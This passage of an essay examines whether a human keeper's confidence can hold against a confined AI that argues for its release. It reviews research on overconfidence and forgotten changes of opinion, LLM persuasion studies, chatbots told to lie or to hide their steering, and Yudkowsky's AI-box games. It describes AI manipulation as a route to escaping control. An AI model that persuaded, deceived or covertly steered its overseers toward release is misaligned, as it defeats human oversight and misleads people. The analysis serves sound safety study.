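The less confident students' initial opinions were slightly more spread out, which raises a correlation, but by a standard correction this would explain a drop only from 0.70 to about 0.66. A more serious limit is that a correlation doesn't show how far or in which direction anyone moved. Some of the confident students may have become more extreme. Subtracting their first ratings from their later ones wouldn't settle this, because the two scales were different.

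#### What the chain of causes rests on

Albarracín and Mitchell propose that confidence leads people to read opposing material, which then changes their minds. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which checks whether an effect shrinks once the supposed step in between is accounted for. When they accounted for which article each student had read, the link between confidence and changed opinions was no longer statistically significant. Their test of the indirect effect, from confidence through reading to changed opinions, fell just short of the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.055), meaning that if there were no indirect effect, results at least this strong would occur about one time in eighteen.

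The writing-task experiment supports the first link, but its participants read no articles and did not have their opinions measured again. The evidence for the second link comes from students who chose their own articles. A student already doubting their position on abortion might choose the opposing article because of those doubts, then report a changed opinion that the article did little to cause. A mediation analysis can't rule this out, however small its p-value, because it treats the articles as if researchers had assigned them at random. To test the whole chain, researchers would have to randomly assign both the confidence manipulation and the reading.

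A further analysis in the same paper found the opposite. When Albarracín and Mitchell accounted for which article students had read, those with low confidence ended up closer to the opposing side than those with high confidence. They conclude that confidence may be an advantage when a persuader can guarantee that the message gets through. This is the best evidence for taking an assurance at face value, although it has the same weakness as the rest. An unconfident student who chooses to read the other side may already be partly persuaded, which would make unconfident readers look easier to persuade than they are.

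Which result applies to a keeper depends on the job. Confidence might help keepers who must read everything the system writes, because they can't choose their exposure. Keepers who decide for themselves how long to talk, or whether to hear one more argument, are like the students who picked their own reading.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. *Do Confident People Behave Differently?* (Albarracín, Wang and Albarracín, 2011) used a survey of 675 Americans around the 2006 elections, which asked how successfully they thought they could defend an opinion. Most (82%) said "very" or "moderately", and 1% said not at all. More confident party supporters were more likely to vote for another party's candidate for the House of Representatives, but there was no such link for the Senate.

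Only about 30 people in the House analysis and 21 in the Senate analysis had deserted their party, so a small real effect could easily show up in one analysis but not the other. Strong partisans also deserted more often than weak ones. The researchers couldn't explain this, and it makes the data look odd. Confident people did pay more attention to politics, but they didn't spend more time on the news. The survey had no questions about whether they followed outlets that disagreed with them, so the researchers couldn't test the proposed explanation.

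#### Resisting, and failing to resist

An experiment by Tormala and Petty, which Albarracín and Mitchell describe, suggests where such confidence comes from. Tormala and Petty asked people to resist a message and told them that it was either strong or weak. Everyone's opinions ended up about equally extreme, but those who thought they had resisted a strong message were more certain of their opinions afterwards. A keeper who has done well in rehearsals against a supposedly expert persuader may therefore have learned less about their own resistance than they think.

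Rucker and Petty showed people a strong advert for a pharmaceutical product and told some of them to list only negative thoughts about it. The advert persuaded them anyway, and they were then more confident in their new, favourable opinion than people who had not tried to find fault. They may have reasoned that they had looked hard for objections and found none. If a keeper went through the same process, arguing back and losing would leave them surer that the system should go free than listening passively would.

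### Remembering that one always thought so

People who say they can't be persuaded often cite their record, which most of them know only from memory. Several experiments suggest that people forget having changed their minds.

In 1970 Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students for their opinions and, about a week later, had them write essays arguing against those opinions. Writing such an essay was a standard way to shift opinions, particularly if students felt they had chosen to do it. Students whose views had shifted misremembered their earlier opinions as the same as their new ones.

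The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a later replication of the method, coordinated by Vaidis and colleagues (2024), with nearly 4,900 participants across 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The theory behind the method predicts that people who feel free to refuse the essay will change their opinions more than people who don't, but in the replication they did not. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) reply to critics of the replication and conclude that there are substantial concerns about the method's reliability.

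The large replication found that people who wrote against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote on something neutral, so writing the essays probably does change opinions. The replication didn't test memory. Bem and McConnell's finding about recall requires only that opinions shifted, for whatever reason, but an experiment that used ordinary persuasion would be safer to rely on.

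PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* (2007) describes a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman on how well people remember their earlier opinions. They asked high school students for their opinions on various social issues, including whether bussing children to schools in other areas would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later the students discussed bussing in small groups. Each group included a student who was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared good arguments against the group's shared view. The discussions changed the students' opinions considerably. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned them that they would check. Students who had been against bussing remembered having been much more in favour of it than they were, and those who had been in favour remembered having been much more against it.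 A comparison group that had not had the discussion remembered their answers fairly well.

Students in the discussion groups mostly thought the discussion had added detail to what they already believed. People who misremember their original view see no change, so they have no reason to look for what influenced them. The students also had an incentive to be accurate, which makes it less likely that they were just saving face.

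There appears to be no direct replication of Goethals and Reckman's experiment, but others have found the same error with different methods. After reading a single article on gun control, Douglas and Sutton's students remembered their earlier opinions as close to their new ones, though they did notice some of the change. In 2018 Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams reported that people who changed their view of spanking children after reading a one-sided text tended to remember their earlier view as closer to the new one than it had been.

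Early experiments with the essay method gave differing results on whether reminding people of their old opinion helps, as Greenwald (1975) describes. One had participants think about their opinions before writing the essay, and another reminded them, just before the final questions, of what they had said a week earlier. Greenwald suspects that this difference in procedure explains the different results. Neither experiment included a persuader who could respond to participants.

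"Nobody has ever changed my mind" is weak evidence of resistance, because people who have often been persuaded to shift their views a little could sincerely say the same. A record of conduct is better evidence. People who say they have never signed a contract on the doorstep or lent money to a stranger can check their bank statements, which don't depend on how well they remember their old opinions.

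## How far conversational AI persuades people, and whether they notice

Most research on resistance to persuasion has used articles, adverts and human persuaders. A keeper would instead face a conversational AI, which can answer each objection as soon as the keeper types it. In the past few years, researchers have measured how much such conversations change people's minds, and some have asked whether people notice.

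Early evidence suggested that AI persuades about as well as people do. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that compared human persuaders with large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, though results varied a lot between studies. Four of the seven studies used single written messages instead of conversations, and three used GPT-3 or its close relatives, which are weak by later standards. One of the others, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found that a chatbot was as persuasive as a three-minute video made by human persuaders, immediately and five weeks later.

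Simon describes a much larger experiment by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political topics with 19 language models. Their opinions moved by about 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages. Models that gave more facts were more persuasive, but tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and background made little difference.

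### A contest with expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which, for a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the average shift in agreement minus the control group's shift, in percentage points.

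The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by providing information. Ordinary online workers could win £10, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems had an effect of about 13 points, much larger than that of any human group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
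|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the proposals themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by only one point, which could easily be chance.

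The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This correlation doesn't show whether each claim persuades a little or whether a long list makes a case look strong. But it suggests that these systems did better because of the volume of what they wrote, and didn't need unusual insight into the person they were talking to.

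Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, because the group averages could hide a few exceptional people. None of the 318 estimates, which count the coached debaters twice, exceeded the AI systems' effect. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations, so the method pulls their estimate towards their group's average, which tends to hide outliers. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16 if all the human persuaders were exactly as good as the AI.

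Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person. These percentages don't show how far people moved, since someone who goes from 45 to 55 counts the same as someone who goes from 5 to 95. A keeper who is firmly against releasing a system would have to move much further to change sides than a person with a mild opinion about a policy.

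### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

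This is reassuring about elections, where a conversation in spring would have to affect a vote in autumn. It is much less reassuring about a keeper, who might agree to release the system during the conversation or the same afternoon. If the release could not be undone, the keeper's second thoughts by the following year would hardly matter.

### Changing minds and changing conduct

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI, to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, or to the control chatbot. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

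Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked whether a conversation that changes opinions also changes behaviour. AI models talked to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another.

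The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

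These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because with only 8 or 15 data points, a moderate link between opinion and action could easily go undetected. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they won (from 16.2 to 23.7 points), which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, the results show that a change in someone's opinion is a poor guide to whether they will act.

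That is partly reassuring, because a keeper who has come to think better of the system might still refuse to release it. But a keeper might also release it without much change of opinion. In the petition experiments, the effect on opinions came mostly from people who did not already support the cause, while the effect on signing came mostly from people who did. A keeper who already feels some sympathy for an AI system may therefore be easier to talk into releasing it, even if that keeper has always said no.

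### Whether people notice false claims

Some people who expect to resist an AI are probably relying on their ability to catch it lying. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with expert persuaders, participants rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", and software checked the partner's factual claims. The ratings had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in suspicion. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

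In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had American participants describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talk to an AI that was told to argue either for or against it and was allowed to lie. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

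People did not see the misleading AI as less trustworthy. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory) and thought it gave them more new information. They rated the two as about equally biased, although 26.5% of the misleading AI's main factual claims were false, compared with 11.8% of the other's. The participants had chosen theories they found half credible, so the misleading AI was confirming their suspicions, which may be why they liked it.

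It's hard to tell from averages how often an AI wins someone over completely, but Costello and colleagues also report how the changes in belief were distributed. About 7% of the people who heard arguments for a theory moved at least 40 points towards it. In a second experiment, with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, one participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went from 49% to 99%. Such large shifts were uncommon, and these participants started out undecided. Newer models may also be less likely to promote conspiracy theories, since GPT-5.2 almost always refused to do so.

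### Whether people notice the attempt

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that talked about non-moral matters. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below.

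Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts in the control conversations hardly changed. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, which would produce the same pattern, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation.

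Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. The ratings are only indirect evidence of that, because a person can see that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still find it no more convincing than a pleasant one that isn't arguing for anything. A modest difference in ratings could also go undetected in a sample of 53. Still, how convincing people found a chatbot was a poor guide to how far it had moved them. Douglas and Sutton's participants were similarly poor judges of how far an article had moved them.

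*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked people directly about the attempt to persuade them. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of several thousand. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of three chatbots. The first listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, the second had instructions to persuade people to choose them, and the third had instructions to persuade people and hide that it was doing so.

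| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% said they had noticed any steering, and about 80% of the books these people named as promoted really were. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the last column. Most people who missed the promotion therefore noticed no steering at all, and those who did notice could usually say what the chatbot was promoting.

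The figures also imply that at least about a third of the people whose choice the chatbot changed did not notice it steering them. Its persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%, so it changed the choice of at least 34 people in every 100. Only 22 in 100 noticed any steering, so even if the chatbot had swayed all 22, at least 12 of the 34 did not notice. The true share is probably higher, because some of those who noticed must have resisted or chosen a sponsored book for their own reasons.

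Salvi and colleagues found that the tactics most closely linked with success were hard to spot. The chatbot added caveats to its descriptions of the other books or described them perfunctorily. Someone watching for a sales pitch might not notice that the chatbot was underselling the alternatives. Warning people and labelling the promoted books "Sponsored" lowered the share who chose one, but only to 55.5%, although *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an intent to persuade does reduce persuasion.

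Sometimes there may be no persuasion attempt for people to notice. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, found that people's opinions moved even when the AI had no instructions to persuade them. A keeper who watches only for arguments about releasing the AI could miss this kind of influence.

### Arguing less with a machine

Arguing back is one of the main ways people resist persuasion, and people seem to do less of it with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the view each person had stated at the start. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed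 their minds more.

Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI cannot change its mind. Many participants described its opinions as fixed or programmed in, so they saw little point in disputing them. A keeper might reason the same way and let the system talk, thinking that listening commits them to nothing. On this evidence, listening silently is more dangerous than disputing what the system says.

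Other evidence suggests that believing they are talking to a machine makes little difference to how far people are persuaded. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* compared a political chatbot that said it was human with one that said it was an AI, and their persuasive effects differed by 0.00 points on its scale immediately afterwards and 0.02 points five weeks later. This may be because people hold political opinions firmly enough to defend them against anyone, whereas few have a settled view on, say, when to exercise. If so, a keeper with firm views about the system would argue as readily with it as with a person. Nobody seems to have compared topics on which people hold firm views with topics on which they don't in one experiment.

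An AI may also influence people by agreeing with them. Stanford University (2026) describes research in which chatbots tended to take the user's side in personal disputes, even when the user described harmful or illegal behaviour. Users became surer that they were right and still preferred the agreeable chatbot. Someone who is wary of an AI that contradicts them might not be wary of one that praises their judgment.

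### Whether people can predict their own susceptibility

A direct test of people's confidence that they can resist an AI would ask them how likely it was to persuade them, let it try, and compare their predictions with the results. No published study appears to do this. Research on AI persuasion measures how far people move, while research on the bias blind spot and the third-person effect measures how far they think they would, but the two are rarely combined.

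The closest evidence comes from four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 tricky questions that had definite answers, such as which way a helium balloon moves in a car that speeds up, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer and to lie if that helped.

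In the first three experiments, participants also filled in a questionnaire about traits that might make them easy to persuade, such as acting on impulse or wanting others to approve of what they buy. People who scored one standard deviation higher gave way about 3.9 percentage points more often. Suppose people give way seven times in ten, which is roughly what happened when they disagreed with the AI. If the scores follow a bell curve, the half who look less susceptible would give way about 67% of the time and the other half about 73%. The likelihood ratio of a low score, as evidence that someone will hold out in a given conversation, is then

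(33/60) ÷ (67/140) ≈ 1.15

This is close to the figure of about 1.2 for people's advance confidence that they could spot phishing emails. The comparison is loose because the questionnaire covers general habits, not people's predictions of how they would respond to an AI. Participants also filled it in after the conversations, which may have affected their answers.

Confidence in a particular answer better predicted whether the AI would change someone's mind, but mainly for people who were right. Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer they were 50% sure of, and still talk 60% out of one they were 90% sure of. For people who were wrong, the same increase in confidence lowered the figure only from 83% to 77%.

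#### The effect of a good record

Jones and colleagues also tested how an AI's past behaviour affects people's trust in it. In their third experiment, the AI gave either right advice or wrong advice in all of the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it always argued for a wrong answer to the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Half of the participants had learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the AI talked people out of their correct answer in the fifth conversation.

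| AI's earlier advice | Participants who learned the right answers | Participants who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who could check the advice learned to distrust the AI that kept misleading them. Those who could not check it yielded to the misleading AI at least as often as to the honest one (48% versus 38%, a gap that could be chance). But checking also made people more vulnerable when an AI that had always been right lied for the first time, because they trusted it.

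A keeper would probably spend months with a system and be able to confirm that it had been useful and accurate. That record is a good reason to believe the system about most things, but not about its own release, where it may have a motive to mislead. The keeper may find it hard to stop trusting it on that one subject.

### How far the results apply to a keeper

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers or students, and they had little reason to resist. Someone who changes an answer about a helium balloon after talking to a chatbot may be behaving sensibly, since the chatbot is usually better at physics. Only a book, part of a £1 bonus or a signature was at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who wouldn't choose to take part in such conversations might respond differently. A keeper would know that the system was trying to get something from them and that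 giving in could be disastrous.

Simon thinks alarm about AI persuasion is overdone because getting people's attention is hard and changing an opinion they already hold is even harder. The difficulty of getting attention matters a great deal to a political campaign, but it barely matters for a confined AI system whose overseer has the job of reading what it writes.

Simon's second obstacle does apply to a keeper, and the evidence on it is mixed. Costello and colleagues chose theories that people were unsure about, and many people who changed sides on British policies may have held only mild opinions. Jones and colleagues found that confident people were harder to move, but the AI still talked many of them out of correct answers they felt sure of. In the policy experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was largest among people who began least in favour of the proposal. Nobody has tested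 an AI on opinions that people have a professional duty to maintain.

The experiments may also understate the persuasion a keeper would face. Most of the conversations lasted less than 15 minutes and used AI systems that were already available to the public, whereas the dispute about keepers concerns AI far more capable than any human. It is less clear that more time would make an AI more persuasive. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, longer conversations were no more persuasive than shorter ones, which is slight evidence against the idea that anyone will give in if an AI talks for long enough. But people who were hard to persuade may have kept the conversation going, which would hide any effect of the extra time, and conversations limited to five minutes are weak evidence about what might happen over weeks.

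## The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Yudkowsky devised an informal test for people who say that no AI could change their minds. One person plays an AI confined to a computer, and another plays the keeper, who could let it out. They talk by text for at least two hours, and the keeper wins by not releasing the AI.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls that the game grew out of a conversation with someone who said it was hard to imagine any words that could overturn a firm resolution made in advance. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI and to pay the other person $10 if they held out as keeper. They could resolve anything beforehand, as strongly as they liked.

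Nathan Russell played the keeper in March 2002 and let the AI out. David McFadzean knew this but was still convinced there was "nothing you could say to convince me". Yudkowsky asked whether that applied to an AI far more capable than any human. After some serious thought, McFadzean said he couldn't imagine anything such an AI could say that would persuade him. They played for $20 in July, and McFadzean let the AI out too.

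Yudkowsky announced both games to a mailing list in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002). When a reader asked what the games were supposed to prove, Yudkowsky replied that people kept telling him they couldn't imagine being persuaded against their will, and that the point was to show that "they are wrong".

### The rules

The rules that Yudkowsky published affect what a result means:

- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The only real stake is the sum the AI player pays if the keeper holds out.
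- The keeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly. Tricking the keeper into typing the words doesn't count. Nor does getting the keeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
- The keeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The keeper has to keep talking for the agreed time.
- The keeper alone decides, and may not consult anyone during the game.
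- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

The AI player may lie, and it decides the result of any test the keeper pretends to run. If the keeper says "I am examining your source code", the AI player describes the code.

The rules make the game hard for the AI player by banning bribes and letting the keeper refuse without giving a reason. They also make it easier by forbidding the keeper to end the conversation early or fetch a colleague. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of keepers but said he didn't have time to run them.

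Yudkowsky wrote these rules after the second game. Russell and McFadzean had agreed only to secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky says he voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both games and wishes he had thought of the keeper's rules earlier. The claim that he offered no bribes in these games, both against people who had sincerely said they couldn't be persuaded, therefore rests largely on his word.

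Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list, objected that the AI player might lie, including when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the keeper has the final say on whether anything broke the rules, and that the AI hasn't won until the keeper announces its release. This protects a keeper from an AI player who cheats, but it doesn't protect the public from two players who agree to report something that didn't happen.

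### Why the conversations are secret

In July 2002, Yudkowsky explained to another reader of the list why he kept the transcripts secret. He thought that people who saw one would say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." If they didn't know what had happened to the keeper, he thought, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that they were safe.

Research on the third-person effect suggests that Yudkowsky was right about how people would read a transcript. But keeping the transcripts secret didn't stop people from believing they could resist. *Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes forum users who knew the outcomes of the first two games. One said he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. Another suspected that the tests were fake.

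That suspicion is the main drawback of secrecy. In a discussion of a later game, a commenter pointed out that a reader who says "I wouldn't have been convinced" may be deluded, but may also be right that the keeper gave in too easily. Without a transcript, outsiders can't tell which. They also can't rule out that the AI player paid the keeper, or that the keeper reported a release to make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. The commenter suggested letting a trusted third party read the conversation and answer a few questions about it, such as whether anyone had paid real money.

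Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone. He says only that there was no "super-clever special trick" and that he did it "the hard way". His later losses also count a little against collusion, since someone arranging the results would have had little reason to arrange losses.

Hal Finney (2002), another reader of the list, proposed a public conversation with the keeper before the game, in which other people would ask why the AI should stay confined and offer reasons of their own. Everyone could then see how committed the keeper was, which would test the sincerity of the assurance without revealing anything about the game. Yudkowsky added the idea to his page of rules, but none of the later games described below seems to have used it.

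### What five games can establish

At first, Yudkowsky agreed to play only against people who favoured confining an AI and said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them to release it. He dropped this rule when people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into letting the AI out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he was losing.

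He says these later challengers were "just curious" and did not seem sincerely convinced that even a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them. The total of three releases in five games therefore includes both keepers who had sincerely said they could not be persuaded and keepers who probably hadn't.

The table gives a 95% interval for each group, which is roughly the range of true rates that the results can't rule out.

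| Games | Keepers who released the AI | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two in 2002, with keepers who were sure of themselves | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
| Three later, for high stakes, with curious keepers | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| All five | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |

The lower end of the last interval is about 15% because, if keepers gave in 15% of the time, three or more releases in five games would happen only about one time in forty. The upper end is about 95% because, at that rate, three or fewer releases would be about as unlikely. A keeper who gives in 15% of the time would be much safer to put in charge of a dangerous system than one who gives in 95% of the time, but five games are too few to distinguish them. The intervals are also calculated as if the keepers were a random sample, but they volunteered and Yudkowsky chose among them. The number of games he played also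 depended on the results, which makes the figures even rougher.

The table is weak evidence that high stakes help keepers resist. Three of the five keepers gave in, and if the stakes made no difference, there would still be a 30% chance that both 2002 keepers were among those three. The keeper who gave in despite high stakes later said that he had started out intending to be indifferent to the money, so large sums may not have been large stakes for everyone.

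The results are more informative about very low rates. If keepers like these gave in only 1% of the time, the probability of at least three releases in five games would be

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. Anyone who thinks a human could almost never win this game therefore has to dispute the reports themselves, or argue that these keepers were unusually easy to persuade.

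### Later games, and games nobody wrote about

Other people have played since. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played 26 games and, like Yudkowsky, won many but not all of his games as the AI. Corwin set no time limit and approached the keepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's keepers had come to him. Corwin's results may therefore be better evidence about how persuadable people are in general than about people who claim they can't be persuaded. Another player had won three games as the AI and lost three by the end of 2013. In *Gatekeeper Victory* (2022), a player who had prepared a new strategy describes failing to persuade the keeper.

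The most detailed account by a losing keeper is *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), by a software engineer who writes as Datawitch. Before the game, Datawitch thought losing was impossible. Unlike McFadzean, Datawitch already believed that a superintelligent AI would succeed, but not a person of roughly equal ability. Datawitch's housemate, known as Ra, played the AI. They played for no money and didn't announce the game publicly beforehand, though Datawitch had told a few friends. After about four hours of conversation, Datawitch released the AI.

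This assurance was narrower than McFadzean's, which makes its failure more striking. But Ra knew Datawitch well, and resisting a housemate is different from resisting a stranger. Datawitch replies that an AI able to read someone's private messages would know them well too.

Under the post, one commenter described winning easily as the keeper against a friend in about 2015. Another had also won as the keeper and wondered whether people fail to report results that seem predictable. If so, releases are heavily overrepresented in published games. Suppose keepers released the AI in 5 games out of 100, and players wrote about four of those five but only ten of the other 95. Four of the 14 reports would describe releases, so readers would put the rate at 29% instead of 5%.

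A record can omit losses without any intent to mislead. Yudkowsky's original page listed only his two wins because he never got around to adding the three later games. He reported the losses in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, and one reader who had known only about the wins became more sceptical after learning of the losses.

Reporting could also be biased the other way. Keepers who gave in may be ashamed to admit it, and those who held out have less reason to object to publishing a transcript. Published transcripts would therefore probably come mostly from failed attempts, and anecdotes mostly from surprising successes, so neither could be used to estimate how often keepers give in.

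### How closely the game resembles guarding an AI

Critics also doubt that the game has much to do with guarding a real AI. *Levels of superpersuasion* objects that the keepers knew they were talking to Yudkowsky. Releasing a character in a game harms nobody, so a keeper who does it after an interesting argument might never release a system they thought could kill people.

Yudkowsky distinguished the experiment from role-playing. He wrote that players in a role-playing game want both sides to have a fair chance, whereas finding that the AI had no chance would have been a perfectly good result for the experiment. That explains why the rules are so lopsided, but it doesn't make the danger feel real to the keeper, and a keeper who feels no danger has one less reason to refuse.

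Some differences between the game and a real case favour the keeper, however. Datawitch points out that a real keeper would have to hold out for as long as the job lasted, against something much more capable than Ra. A real AI could also offer real benefits, which the rules forbid the AI player to do. Nobody knows whether these differences outweigh the absence of fear in the game. Larger bets would help to find out. One commenter on Datawitch's post offered to stake $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000, so anyone who thought they had better than one chance in eleven of winning should have wanted to accept. A keeper with $10,000 at stake would be closer to a real one, but would still have far less to lose.

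*Levels of superpersuasion* also notes that prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison. Guards face this test every day with real consequences, so their experience suggests that persuaders of ordinary ability seldom succeed. But a guard usually can't release anyone on his own authority, and the other guards would notice. The prison record is therefore better evidence that procedures and colleagues work than that any one guard is hard to persuade. Yudkowsky's rules remove both safeguards, and a keeper's assurance that he would resist matters most when he is alone.

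The keepers were also an unusual group, since most belonged to a small community that discusses the dangers of advanced AI, and many knew Yudkowsky's work. Such people may find his arguments more compelling than others would, or may be more willing to lose a game for a cause they support. But they may also resemble the staff of an AI project more than random members of the public would, because a real keeper would very likely have read the same arguments and know some of the same people.

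Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than none. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) write in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that the literature acknowledges this threat but has not yet studied it systematically.

### What the objections leave standing

Yudkowsky set out to refute the claim that no one who has firmly decided not to release an AI can be talked into it. A single counterexample disproves this claim, however biased the sample it came from. Unreported victories by keepers would only lower the estimated rate of failure.

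The role-play objection is also weaker here. McFadzean said that he would keep a real AI confined, but he also said that Yudkowsky could say nothing to make him release one in the game. They tested that second claim and it failed, even though McFadzean had thought about it and knew that Russell's assurance had failed. Datawitch's assurance was also about the game. If any of these three reports is honest, a sincere assurance has failed at least once against a merely human persuader.

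It seems more likely than not that at least one of the three reports is true, since they come from different people, more than twenty years apart. But because of the secrecy, it is impossible to rule out that all three are false or leave out something important, such as a private agreement.

The games are better evidence about the keepers who gave in than about those who held out. A keeper who gives in to a person would presumably do no better against a more skilful persuader. But holding out against a person is easier than the real job would be, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems already out-persuade elite human debaters on questions of policy.

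## The argument that a keeper's assurance is weak evidence

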